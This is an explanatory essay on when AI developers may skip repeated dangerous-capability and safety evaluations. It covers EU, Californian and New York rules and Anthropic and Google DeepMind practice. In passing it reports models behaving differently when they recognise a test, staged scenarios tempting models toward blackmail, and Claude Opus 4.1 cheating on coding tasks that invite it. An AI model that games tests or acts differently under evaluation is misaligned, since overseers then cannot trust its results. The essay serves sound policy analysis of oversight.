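# Waiving repeated capability and safety evaluations of AI models on design arguments

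## What it means to waive a repeated evaluation

Companies that build large AI models test them before release for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, and for unsafe behaviour, such as going along with harmful requests. They test again when a model changes, when a successor appears, or when a set time has passed. A waiver is a reasoned decision to skip a repeat test that would otherwise be due. The case for a waiver is often a design argument, which relies on how the developer built or trained the model, or on which earlier model it came from, rather than on new test results.

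Google DeepMind faced such a decision in late 2025, when it wanted to release Gemini 3 Flash, a model from its faster and cheaper line that it had built from its large model, Gemini 3 Pro. It had already tested Pro for severe risks, and it decided that it did not need to repeat all of those tests on Flash. The *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* (2025) argues briefly that Pro had reached none of the company's "critical capability levels" and Flash is less capable than Pro, so Flash was unlikely to reach any of them and Pro's results could stand in for Flash's. The *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report*, named after the Frontier Safety Framework, the company's policy on severe risks, defines a critical capability level as the minimum set of capabilities a model would need to cause severe harm along one of the main foreseeable paths. Pro's evaluation had covered weapons of mass destruction, cybersecurity, machine-learning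 research and harmful manipulation, plus an exploratory look at misalignment, meaning a model that pursues aims its developers did not intend.

Google DeepMind still ran automated content-safety tests on Flash, and specialist teams tried by hand to get it to produce harmful material.

### Capability, behaviour and elicitation

The tests Google DeepMind skipped were capability evaluations, which measure what a model can do when someone prompts it well, gives it tools or fine-tunes it (trains it further on selected examples), regardless of what it tends to do without that help. It kept the safety evaluations, which measure how a model tends to behave (its propensity) or how well its safeguards hold.

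Knowing which model a new one descends from helps more in predicting its capabilities than its behaviour. For severe risks, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) relies on the results of the previous model, 3.7 Flash, because the company's assessments had found no meaningful new capabilities in those domains. But on the automated test of safety in several languages, the new model scored 5.4 percentage points worse than the old one. Reviewers who read the flagged answers judged the losses to be overwhelmingly false alarms or not egregious, so the decline may be mild, but nobody could have predicted it from the model's descent alone.

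Evaluations also differ in weight. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report by an industry body of AI developers, describes three common types:

- A relative assessment compares a new model's scores, mostly on automated benchmarks, with those of a model that evaluators have already examined.
- A bottleneck assessment checks for a specific skill that experts think stands between an attacker and serious harm, such as practical laboratory work.
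- A threat simulation runs through much of an attack from end to end, for example by giving one group of novices the model and another group only ordinary resources, and comparing how far each gets.

A full evaluation is the complete set that a given rule requires, and it may include all three. A lighter-touch evaluation is a cheaper, usually automated test that a developer runs between full evaluations. Relative assessments work well for this purpose.

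All capability results depend on elicitation, the effort that testers put into bringing out what a model can do. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a security benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of the memory flaws of one type when the benchmark's makers tested it. When another team gave the same model better supporting software (a scaffold), it exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% with several. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations can establish lower bounds on capability but not upper bounds. A pass means that these testers, with these tools, did not find the capability, so a waiver based on an old pass carries forward whatever the original testers missed.

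### Why a test falls due again

There are four reasons to repeat an evaluation, and a fact about a model's design bears on them very unequally.

**The model changed.** Design facts are most useful here, because if a developer can show that an update left the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) exactly as they were, this reason for a retest no longer applies. Descent from a tested model is weaker evidence. Gemini 3.5 Flash, released in May 2026, belongs to the same light product line as 3 Flash, yet Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026) reports that it beats the larger 3.1 Pro on tests of command-line work (76.2% against 70.3%) and financial analysis (57.9% against 43.0%), while trailing it on academic reasoning and abstract puzzles. The company still relied on 3.1 Pro's results. Since Flash was no longer simply the weaker model, it argued instead that its assessments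 had found no material gain in the domains that matter for severe risk. Three months later it separately evaluated 3.7 Flash, two models further along the line. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) reports that this model reached the alert threshold, an early-warning mark short of the critical level, for both weapons of mass destruction and cyber attacks. This shows that a shared product line is poor evidence for waiving a retest, though it doesn't show that the earlier reliance on 3.1 Pro was a mistake, since 3.7 Flash is a stronger model than 3.5 Flash.

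**The affordances changed.** Affordances are the tools, network access, computing time and other systems that a model's setting lets it use. The same weights can fail a bottleneck test without internet access and pass with it. A developer can't justify a waiver here with facts about how it trained the model, but it may be able to with facts about the product. If the product has no network connection and caps the length of a task, the developer can argue that those limits make a repeat unnecessary, as long as they stay in place and no one else obtains the weights.

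**Test methods improved.** The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the security company Irregular let models use far more tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, on hacking tasks than testers usually allow. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that recent models could make productive use of 10 to 50 times the usual token budget. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. AISI also found that the measured trend in progress was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million, according to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*. AISI cautions that these results are for cyber tasks and may not carry over to other fields. Still, arguing that "nothing has changed" in a model doesn't answer this reason for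 a retest, since nothing had changed in GPT-4 Turbo either. The only design fact that might support a waiver is that the model lacks something so basic that no test method could make up for it.

After a model is released, outsiders discover new prompting techniques and build new tools, which may unlock capabilities months later that nobody could reach at launch. Attackers can also combine models, using one for ideas and another for the details that the first gets wrong. The Frontier Model Forum therefore suggests that developers leave some buffer for better techniques, or treat results as valid for a limited time. Even a complete description of the model doesn't include the techniques and tools that other people have developed since its release.

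A developer requesting a waiver should therefore state why the test fell due. Even with an excellent argument that a new version adds nothing, the developer may still have to retest because the old result is eighteen months old.

### Waiver, reduction, postponement, scope

People use "skipping a test" for several different decisions. With a waiver, a test falls due and nobody runs it. Google DeepMind waived the severe-risk evaluation for 3 Flash, though it does not use that word. A reduction keeps part of the evaluation. For 3.5 Flash, the company generally relied on 3.1 Pro but ran additional cyber tests because earlier models in the series had reached the cyber alert threshold. It found that 3.5 Flash remained below the critical level. Anthropic describes Claude Haiku 4.5 as smaller and faster than its other recent models, but the *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card* still lists automated biological-risk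 evaluations, so smaller models are not always exempt from new testing. Reductions can also apply to outside testing. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) suggests that when a developer releases a minor update, external evaluators might need only enough access to query the model and read its answers.

A developer that postpones an evaluation still has to do it. Some developers put precautionary safeguards in place, release a model to a limited group, and continue testing in parallel. This can be sensible, but the postponed evaluation needs a date, because without one the postponement becomes a waiver that nobody has argued for.

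Narrower scope means that the rule never covered the model, so no test was due and there is nothing to waive. A Frontier Model Forum report describes developers who set a threshold of training computation below which models bypass these assessments, unless a model has specialised capabilities, as one trained mainly on biological sequence data might. According to the same report, models that developers expect to stay well below the frontier on broad benchmarks typically bypass them too. The model goes untested in either case, but the people who write a scope rule decide in advance for a whole class of models, whereas a waiver needs reasons specific to the model at hand.

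### The four grounds

Someone who wants a waiver can offer four kinds of reason:

1. Nothing relevant has changed since the last evaluation.
2. The model is no riskier than one that evaluators have already tested. (The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI has a term for this, a "similarly safe or safer model".)
3. The model lacks something that the dangerous capability needs. Safety researchers call the general form an inability argument: the model is safe because it cannot do the harmful thing, even without safeguards.
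4. The model reliably behaves well. It refuses harmful requests, say, or acts honestly.

A developer can argue sameness from version records, comparative risk from the way it derived one model from another, and a missing ingredient from the training data or the layout of the product. These are all design arguments as long as the evidence is about how the model or product was built. In practice, comparisons with an older model tend to rely on tests as well. Anthropic writes on its Transparency Hub that Claude Sonnet 5.5 is less capable than Claude Opus 5.5 on most of its tests, a claim based on testing both models. Google DeepMind's case for 3.5 Flash likewise cites its own assessments. Mixed cases like these may well be stronger than those based on design alone, but the reader of a waiver request needs to know which parts of the case rest on design.

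Good behaviour is a different kind of ground for a waiver. A developer that leaves a tool out of a product can show that the tool is absent from the design, but it can't show honesty that way. It trains the model to give honest answers and then checks whether it does, so "the model is honest" is a summary of observations from earlier tests and use. Those observations may be very numerous, though, and the Frontier Model Forum expects the record of deployed models to yield insights about risks and about how well mitigations work.

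Capability evaluations often use versions of a model trained to refuse less, because people with modest resources can get round refusals by clever prompting or basic fine-tuning. In those tests, the model's habit of refusing has no bearing on the result. Safety evaluations do test that habit, but the observations may mislead. Anthropic chose not to report full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on a set of staged scenarios that tempted the model towards blackmail, attempted murder and framing someone for a crime. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, quotes Anthropic's explanation that the model showed many clear signs of recognising that it was in a test, so Anthropic did not trust its conduct there to represent its conduct in a real emergency. Google DeepMind found the same ability, known as evaluation awareness, in 3.7 Flash, which could correctly tell when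 it was in a testing environment but could not get round the restrictions there.

Barnett and Thiergart go further and claim that staged temptations can reveal misalignment through bad behaviour but can never give robust evidence of alignment. That probably isn't true of every behavioural property, since a model is unlikely to fake a low rate of rude replies. But the objection is serious for the properties that matter most in severe-risk decisions, and a waiver that rests on good conduct alone has to answer it.

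### What a test costs, and what skipping one may cost

The published cost of computation varies widely with the kind of test. *EarlyEval* (2026) reports several hundred dollars for one pass of a current model through SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of programming tasks, and over $2,200 for the most expensive model on a version with images. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article on the Hugging Face site, reports about $9,500 for one run of PaperBench, in which a model tries to replicate twenty research papers, and about $40,000 for a sweep of nine models across nine benchmarks. Running the sweep eight times for statistical reliability would cost about $320,000. Evaluators can shrink static question sets by a factor of 100 or more and still rank models in nearly the same order, but they can shrink tests of agents, which act over many steps, by a factor of only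 2 to 3.5. AISI's long hacking runs averaged only about $10 each, but a usable estimate needs many tasks and many repeats of each. A speaker in *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI, guessed that thorough and timely evaluation might cost millions of dollars a year.

Most of these prices are for general benchmarks. Dangerous-capability evaluations also need expert red-teamers and biologists to design the tasks and judge the answers, and the developer's own staff to support outside evaluators and keep their access secure. The Frontier Model Forum says that a relative assessment takes days, and that a bottleneck assessment of a model near a threshold of concern takes from a few days to a couple of weeks, or longer if something worrying turns up. It calls threat simulations extremely resource intensive and doubts that developers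 can run them on every model. Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators get anything from no time before release to more than 20 working days. The computing cost of a retest is small compared with a training bill of $50 million to $100 million. I suspect that shortages of time and experts create more demand for waivers than the cost does.

But skipping a test could also mean missing a danger, if the model has the capability and the developer releases it without knowing. A needless test wastes a known and bounded amount, whereas the loss from a missed danger may have no obvious limit. Let *p* be the chance that the model is dangerous despite the argument for the waiver, *d* the chance that the test would catch this in time, *L* the harm avoided by catching it, and *C* the cost of the test. On expected cost alone, skipping the test makes sense only if *p* × *d* × *L* is less than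 *C*. Suppose, with invented but plausible numbers, that the test costs $1 million and catches the problem half the time, and that the harm is $10 billion. Then *p* has to be below 1 in 5,000.

The factor *d* deserves as much attention as *p*. A badly elicited retest catches little, and repeating it produces mostly paperwork. But few people could honestly claim to know *p* to within one part in 5,000 for a new model. The Frontier Model Forum accepts that developers may err on the side of sending too many models for further assessment, because missing a capability is worse than running an extra test. With the same invented numbers, a few days of automated comparison that cut *p* from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 would be worth millions of dollars.

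## Where laws and codes allow an evaluation to be skipped

A rule may require a test even when the test is not expected to be worth running, so anyone who wants a waiver must first check which rules apply and what exceptions they allow. In the European Union, the AI Act requires companies to evaluate the most advanced models, and a voluntary code of practice sets out when. In the United States, California and New York leave most of the detail to developers' own policies.

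### Article 52 of the EU AI Act

The Act places its heaviest duties on providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". A provider is the company or other body that develops a model and puts it on the EU market. Systemic risk is, roughly, the danger of large-scale harm to public health, safety, security or fundamental rights from the capabilities of the most advanced models. Providers of these models must evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The Act presumes that a model is in this class if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps).

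Some large models fall outside these rules because they can do only one kind of task. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the example of a model trained with 10²⁴ operations solely to transcribe speech. That is ten times the computation at which the Commission normally treats a language model as general-purpose, but the model is too narrow to count as one, so these rules don't require its provider to evaluate it.

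According to the European Commission's *Article 52* (official text as of 27 July 2026), the provider of a general-purpose model must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching the 10²⁵ threshold, or of learning that it will. With the notification, the provider may submit "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk because of its "specific characteristics". The Commission then accepts or rejects those arguments.

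The Commission expects providers to estimate their computation before the main training run starts, and to notify it within two weeks if the estimate exceeds the threshold. A provider may therefore have to make its design argument before the model exists, using only plans and forecasts.

The guidelines allow for this. The European Commission asks for whatever the provider knows at that point about the model's actual or expected capabilities, including benchmark scores or forecasts of them. A provider can make such forecasts from scaling analyses, which project a model's performance from its size, data and computation. The Commission also strongly advises providers to send other information that bears on capability:

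- the model's architecture and number of parameters
- the number of training examples, and how the provider selected and processed the data
- the training techniques
- the kinds of input and output the model handles, the tools it is likely to use, and how much text it can take in at once.

Most of these are design facts, which supplement the capability evidence but don't replace it. The provider also bears the burden of proof. To rebut the presumption, its arguments must "manifestly" call into question whether the model has high-impact capabilities, which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Commission will consider how far the model's training exceeds the threshold, so a provider has an easier case if its model is just above the threshold than if it is far above.

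Under this definition, the Commission compares a model with the most advanced ones at the time of notification. As those improve, a model that would have failed the test two years ago might pass it now, although it could help an attacker just as much as before. Article 52 is therefore a poor guide to whether a model is dangerous in absolute terms. The Act partly remedies this by letting the Commission designate a model as posing systemic risk on other criteria, even after accepting the provider's arguments.

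A provider could also concede that its model has high-impact capabilities but argue that it poses no systemic risk. The Commission does not accept existing or planned safeguards as grounds for excluding a model from the systemic-risk class, because the underlying risk remains and the provider must keep assessing and reducing it. The EU's code of practice counts training a model to refuse certain requests as a safeguard, so a record of refusals does not justify an exclusion under Article 52.

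The code also counts filtering the training data as a safeguard, whereas the Commission's guidelines list data selection as evidence about capability. The first route depends on a model's general capabilities, so even a good argument that the model lacks one dangerous skill is too narrow. A provider that had removed advanced virology from its training data might cite the removal as evidence about capability, but a model that knows no virology can still match the best models at programming and reasoning.

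### What happens after the Commission decides

If the Commission intends to refuse, it must send the provider a draft decision and hear its side, and the provider has a right to see the Commission's file. The final decision must give reasons. A refusal confirms that the model belongs in the systemic-risk class, and the provider's duties apply from the moment the model met the condition for that class. Submitting the argument does not suspend those duties, and Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission's answer.

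If the Commission accepts the argument, the duties end on the day it informs the provider. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts behind the decision change substantially, or if the information turns out to have been substantially incomplete, incorrect or misleading. For example, a provider whose argument relied on forecast benchmark scores would have to notify the Commission again if the finished model scored much higher. The Commission can then reverse its decision.

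Article 52 also lets providers ask for a reassessment, but only for models that the Commission designated on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. Providers must wait at least six months after the designation and give objective, detailed and new reasons.

A successful argument removes every duty attached to the class, including evaluation, incident reporting and cybersecurity. The Commission weighs reasons specific to one model, as it would for a waiver, but the effect is to change the scope of the rules. The argument therefore doesn't suit a developer that accepts the classification and only wants to avoid repeating a biology test.

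The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively, but they show how the Commission will enforce it. According to the guidelines, the Commission's enforcement powers, including fines, began to apply on 2 August 2026. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

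### Reusing earlier assessments under the EU Code of Practice

Providers that stay in the class can follow the Code of Practice to show that they comply with the Act. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes it as a voluntary tool that independent experts prepared and published in July 2025. The signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, while xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security. A provider that has not signed must still comply with the Act and tell the Commission how it plans to do so, and it can't simply cite the Code's exceptions.

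The safety chapter has two layers of testing. Throughout a model's life, signatories run lighter-touch evaluations at points they choose and justify in advance, such as after a set time, after a set amount of computation, or when user access changes. They carry out a full assessment before they put the model on the market, and again when certain later events occur or a periodic report is due. The full assessment includes rigorous model evaluations, with a serious effort to elicit the model's capabilities.

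*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, allows signatories to reuse earlier work in two places. Under Recital (c), one of the chapter's opening statements of principle, signatories "need not duplicate assessments that are still appropriate" to the model's systemic risks. Measure 1.2 applies the same idea to the full assessment, but covers only "the model's previous" assessments. On a strict reading, a company can use Measure 1.2 to reuse results for the same model, but needs some other basis for using results from a different one.

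Much then depends on what counts as the same model. Under the Commission's broad definition in its guidelines, a model's life begins with the main training run, and anything the provider later develops from that run is part of the same model. The Commission acknowledges that some techniques make the boundary hard to draw, including distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another. A fine-tuned update is fairly clearly the same model, but this is much less certain for a small model that has had its own training run and is then distilled from a large one.

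The old assessment must also be "still appropriate". The Code defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk, whether through accepted best practice or something more advanced. An assessment can therefore stop being appropriate even if the model hasn't changed. For example, AISI's findings on token budgets give a company reason to doubt a cyber test that it ran on a small budget. The company might still reuse its analysis of how an attacker would use the model, since a larger token budget affects the test score more directly than the plan of attack.

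Recital (a) also contains the Code's clearest basis for replacing an elaborate test with a simpler argument. Signatories will often need methods at least as good as the state of the art, unless they can "conclusively" rule out the risk with less advanced ones. Few design arguments about a general-purpose model could meet that standard. A company might meet it for a risk that depends on a function the model plainly lacks, such as the ability to produce speech, but would struggle to meet it for biological or cyber risk.

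### When a six-monthly update is unnecessary

Signatories must send the EU's AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models, a report explaining why a model's risks are acceptable. They must update the report at least every six months for their most capable models on the market. Under Measure 1.2, a periodic update requires a new full assessment, so a company that is exempt from the update can avoid a great deal of testing.

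Measure 7.6 has three such exceptions, and any one of them is enough.

The exception applies only if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances are all the same as when the company last reported. Samwald and colleagues refer to "material" changes elsewhere in the same measure but leave that word out here, so a cautious company would not use the exception even after a small change whose effect it considers trivial. The company also needs evidence that the model's behaviour and tools have not changed, not just its weights.

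**A more capable model will arrive in less than a month.** This exception saves a company from writing a report about a model that will soon no longer be its most capable. It does not depend on the old model's safety. The Code does not cover delayed launches, but the sensible reading is that the update becomes due again once the company no longer expects to meet the date.

**The model is "similarly safe or safer".** For every systemic risk it has identified, the company must show that the model adds no material risk over a reference model that has already passed. The criteria combine risk scenarios, lightweight benchmarks and known differences between the two models.

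These exceptions cover only the periodic update. The company must still update the report if a serious incident or a material change undermines the reasons for accepting the model's risks. For example, if a company adds a web browser to a fully assessed model already on the market, and the browser materially widens what the model can do, the company can't claim that the model is unchanged. Because it is making the change deliberately, it must finish a new full assessment before releasing the new version. It may reuse the parts of the old assessment that browsing does not affect. To reuse a biology test run without internet access, it would need to explain why the test remains informative, which could be difficult.

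### What "similarly safe or safer" status removes

The status has three other effects. A company with a qualifying model does not need to:

- **Arrange independent external evaluation.** For other models, outside experts must test the model as part of the full assessment.
- **Give outside evaluators free access after release.** They would normally receive the most capable version on the market, the version with the fewest safeguards, and any available record of the models' reasoning.
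- **Publish a summary of its report on the model.** A company is also free from publishing a summary of its general safety framework if all its models have the status.

For outside testing and access, "similarly safe" status applies to one risk at a time. If a model has that status for manipulation but not for cyber attacks, the company must still give outsiders a chance to test its hacking ability.

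None of this expressly excuses a company from running its own evaluations of the model before release. In the Code, external evaluations come "in addition to internal model evaluations", and the exception covers only the external ones. A company also can't claim the status on a design argument alone, because it has to identify the risks and run benchmarks.

One passage complicates this reading. If a reference model loses its standing and the company can't find another within six months, the company must complete "all previously exempted and/or reduced parts" of the full assessment for the model that relied on it. This suggests the drafters expected the status to reduce the full assessment in some way. They may have meant only the external evaluations, which form part of it, or also internal tests that a company had cut back as disproportionate. A company that skips its internal tests altogether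 would be taking a considerable risk by relying on a few ambiguous words in an appendix. It would do better to run a reduced set and rely on recital (c) for the rest, explaining result by result why the earlier evidence still holds.

The company first judges for itself whether any of these exceptions applies. If it relies on a model's similarly safe status, it must justify that claim in its report to the AI Office. Its judgement can still be challenged even if it has signed the Code, because the drafters state that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. They also ask readers to interpret every measure in light of its purpose, which is to assess and reduce systemic risk, so a literal reading of the text is a weak argument under the Code for skipping a useful test.

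### Other exceptions in the Code

A company may also skip external evaluation if it has looked early for qualified evaluators and failed to appoint any. The Code suggests a public call that stays open for 20 business days. This exception addresses a shortage of evaluators and is not evidence that the model is safer. The company must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable and explain in its report how it met the condition.

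Under a different exception, a company need not follow the Code's security measures against theft if its model is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download, on the reasoning that a thief would gain little from stealing it. The exception does not change the company's evaluation duties. To use it, the company needs some evidence about both models.

Two provisions reduce or delay reporting without waiving the tests. Small and medium-sized companies may put less detail in their reports. Any signatory acting in good faith may deliver a report up to 15 business days late if it first sends an interim version with its main reasons for going ahead.

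The AI Office and the Code's signatories meet in a joint taskforce to discuss how to apply the Code. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* describes a meeting in July 2026, shortly before the enforcement powers began. The AI Office explained how information about a model's use after release can complement evaluations before release. Participants also discussed "marginal-risk" clauses, under which a company might proceed with a more capable model because a competitor has deployed a potentially unsafe one. The AI Office wanted companies to use such clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards. That caution is relevant to waivers because a company may be tempted to skip a test when a rival has released an equally dangerous model, even though the rival's release is not evidence about the company's own model.

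### California's abandoned exemption

SB 1047, a bill California's legislature considered in 2024, would have allowed design arguments much more openly. It would have required developers of very large models to take precautions against catastrophic misuse. Earlier versions included a "limited duty exemption", which would have released a developer from most of those precautions.

To qualify, a developer had to be able to reasonably exclude the possibility that its model had a hazardous capability or came close to having one. Hazardous capabilities included significant help with weapons that could cause mass casualties. The developer had to leave a reasonable safety margin and allow for changes people might make to the model after training.

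A developer could claim the exemption before training began if it expected the new model to score lower than a suitable comparison model on all the relevant benchmarks and to have no greater general capability. The comparison model could be one that plainly lacked hazardous capabilities or one that already had an exemption. A developer that could not make that case in advance could test the finished model and claim the exemption based on the results. Claiming it before training relied on a forecast, much like an early argument under Article 52, but the California developer would have made the decision itself and certified it to the state.

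Critics objected to the certification, which developers would have made under penalty of perjury. Many feared that developers could be prosecuted for an honest mistake about an unpredictable technology, although the exemption was optional and the bill allowed for good-faith errors. Committee amendments removed the exemption in the summer of 2024. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, so nobody learned how developers would have used such a provision.

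Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argued that removing the exemption raised costs without adding safety. His argument is persuasive for a model that is clearly less capable than others already known to be harmless. Its developer would have had to write and maintain a full set of precautions against dangers the model could not pose, and its staff could have spent that time on a riskier model.

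The argument is weaker for models near the line. The exemption let the developer, which had the most to gain, decide whether its own model qualified, and a wrong decision could remove the precautions that might have exposed the mistake. If the first exempt model was more dangerous than its developer believed, the error also carried through the chain of comparisons to every later model that relied on it. A narrower exemption, with a regulator checking the first model in each chain, might have kept most of the savings Greenblatt wanted.

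### Current American rules

In 2025, California passed a different law, SB 53, which applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its main duties apply to large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework describing how they assess catastrophic risks, follow it, and review it at least once a year. All covered developers must publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one, and large developers must include a summary of their risk assessments.

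SB 53 requires a large developer to explain in its own framework how it decides that a modification is substantial enough for a new report. The law does not prescribe a set of tests, so it needs no list of exceptions. Skipping a biology evaluation may break the law if the framework promises one for every new model, but may be lawful if the framework allows the developer to rely on results from a similar model. The yearly review covers the framework and does not by itself require the developer to retest every model.

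This gives developers considerable freedom and a reason to write down their exceptions before they need them. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about how a large developer carries out its framework, so a company that relied on an old result should not describe it as new.

Under New York's RAISE Act, too, whether a developer may skip a test depends mainly on its own written policy. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, after agreeing with the legislature on changes that would bring it closer to California's law.

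Federal testing of AI models before release has relied on voluntary agreements. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first of these in 2024 with the US AI Safety Institute, which the government has since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The agreements gave the institute access to major new models before and after release. A developer that wants to leave a model out has to check the terms of its agreement and consult the agency's staff.

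The table sets out the main rules by the size of the relief and the person or body that grants it.

| Rule | What a developer may skip | Ground | Who decides |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, Article 52(2) | All duties specific to the systemic-risk class, including evaluation | The model's specific characteristics mean that it poses no systemic risk; safeguards do not count | The Commission |
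| EU Code, recital (c) and Measure 1.2 | Repeating parts of an earlier assessment | The earlier work is still appropriate | The signatory, subject to the AI Office's oversight |
| EU Code, Measure 7.6 | A six-monthly report update and the full assessment behind it | The model is unchanged, a more capable one will arrive within a month, or the model is similarly safe for every identified risk | The signatory, subject to the AI Office's oversight |
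| EU Code, similarly safe or safer status | External evaluation, free access for outside evaluators, and published summaries; no express waiver of internal evaluation | No material increase in risk over a reference model | The signatory, with a justification to the AI Office |
| EU Code, Appendix 3.5 | External evaluation | An early search failed to produce a qualified evaluator | The signatory, with a justification to the AI Office |
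| California SB 1047, early versions (never law) | Most of the bill's precautions | The developer could reasonably exclude hazardous capabilities, with a safety margin | The developer, by certifying to the state |
| California SB 53 | Tests that the developer's own framework does not require | The terms of that framework | The developer, subject to state enforcement |
| New York RAISE Act | Tests that the developer's own written policy does not require | The terms of that policy | The developer, subject to state enforcement |
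| US federal testing agreements | Whatever the agreement leaves out | The terms of the agreement | The developer and the agency |

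## How AI developers decide that a new model needs less testing

California and New York leave most decisions about retesting to developers' own policies, so a request for a waiver often begins with those policies. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary policy on catastrophic risks first published in September 2023, has a long public record of changes. Anthropic has twice rewritten its rule for when a model needs new tests, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind have made similar changes.

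### Effective compute and the calendar

Anthropic's first version called for tests whenever a model's "effective compute" had grown fourfold, and every three months in any case.

Counting training operations alone misses improvements in training methods, which can produce a stronger model from the same number of operations. Effective compute accounts for both. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), a new model has *K* times the effective compute of an older one if it performs as well on the relevant tasks as the older one would have done with *K* times the training compute. To estimate *K*, a developer can plot performance against compute for the old training method, then find the compute at which the curve reaches the new model's score. In an example from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), using three times the compute three times as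 efficiently gives nine times the effective compute. A rule requiring new tests after a fourfold increase in effective compute would apply to that model, even though the number of operations only tripled.

Anthropic planned to track effective compute during pretraining, the first stage in which a model learns from a large body of data, and described the method as an open research question. But fine-tuning, better prompts and better supporting software also make a model more capable after pretraining, and the pretraining measurement doesn't include those gains. Anthropic had no metric for them, so it used elapsed time as a proxy. The time trigger is therefore harder to dispute than the compute trigger, because it depends on a date rather than an estimate of *K*.

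In an October 2024 review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic said it had finished its latest evaluations three days after the three-month deadline, and that its teams had used the extra days to improve their elicitation. Some tests still lacked basic techniques, such as asking the model to reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. The company lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed, lower-quality work, which is a reasonable justification for testing less often.

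Under Anthropic's first policy, a model that passed its tests was supposed to need at least six times as much effective compute to reach the dangerous level, so that the company could scale up fourfold before the next test without reaching that level. The same review acknowledges that the evaluations in one domain were not explicitly designed to establish this buffer, and that Anthropic's techniques could not predict it with confidence. The company relied on rough predictions and judged the risk minimal. Without a known buffer, a fourfold trigger sets when a developer tests again but doesn't show that skipping the tests in between is safe.

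### The "notably more capable" test

Version 2 of the policy, from October 2024, turned these triggers into a two-stage procedure. Anthropic would first run a preliminary assessment to see whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one that had been comprehensively assessed. A model met that standard if its performance on automated tests in risky domains had improved by the equivalent of a fourfold increase in effective compute, or if six months' worth of fine-tuning and other elicitation improvements had accumulated. The policy required no further testing of models that fell below this standard, although the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of implementing the policy, could still order a comprehensive assessment.

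This made waivers easier to obtain. Anthropic no longer had to argue that skipping a particular test was harmless, because a model that fell below the standard was automatically exempt. The maximum time before a required retest also doubled.

A series of small updates could still trigger a comprehensive assessment, because each new model was compared with the last model that had received one, which was not necessarily the last model released. Suppose a developer releases three updates in a row, each with 1.7 times the effective compute of the one before. The second has about 2.9 times the effective compute of the original and needs no comprehensive assessment. The third has about 4.9 times and does need one. If the developer could compare each update only with its immediate predecessor, it could keep releasing updates of this size, and only the time-based trigger would ever require a comprehensive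 assessment.

A comprehensive assessment also had to include informal forecasts of how much further training and elicitation would improve the results before the next assessment. These forecasts matter because they show anyone who later relies on the assessment how much improvement the original testers had allowed for.

### Claude Opus 4.1

Anthropic applied the version 2 rule to Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2025. Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025) describes the model as an incremental improvement on Claude Opus 4, which the company had assessed comprehensively three months earlier. Opus 4.1 met neither condition for being notably more capable, so the policy required no new evaluations of severe risk.

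Anthropic ran some evaluations anyway, but only automated ones. It left out trials that measure how much a model helps human participants, sessions with expert red-teamers, one of its two internal suites of AI research tasks, and a survey of staff who used the model. It also ran no new pre-release tests with government partners because it considered their work on Opus 4 still relevant.

The company explicitly cited the model's design as its reason for reducing the alignment assessment, which looks for deception, self-preservation and similar behaviour. It expected a model built this way to have behavioural traits "largely" similar to those of Opus 4, so it looked mainly for large, unexpected shifts. An automated auditor still held 1,160 simulated conversations with each of three models, built from 290 starting scenarios, and a scorer rated the conversations for concerning behaviour.

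The expectation mostly held up:

| Test | Opus 4 | Opus 4.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hacking challenges solved, out of 35 | 16 | 18 |
| Hard programming problems solved on average, out of 42 | 16.6 | 18.4 |
| Score on novel biological engineering questions | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Score on the second long virology task | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Harmless responses to clearly harmful requests | 97.27% | 98.76% |
| Cheating on coding tasks that tempt models to cheat | 9% | 12% |

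Opus 4.1 also cooperated with the most serious attempts at misuse about 25% less often than its predecessor in the auditor's conversations, but it may have been slightly more inclined to game its coding tasks. One could not have inferred either change from the fact that the model was an incremental update.

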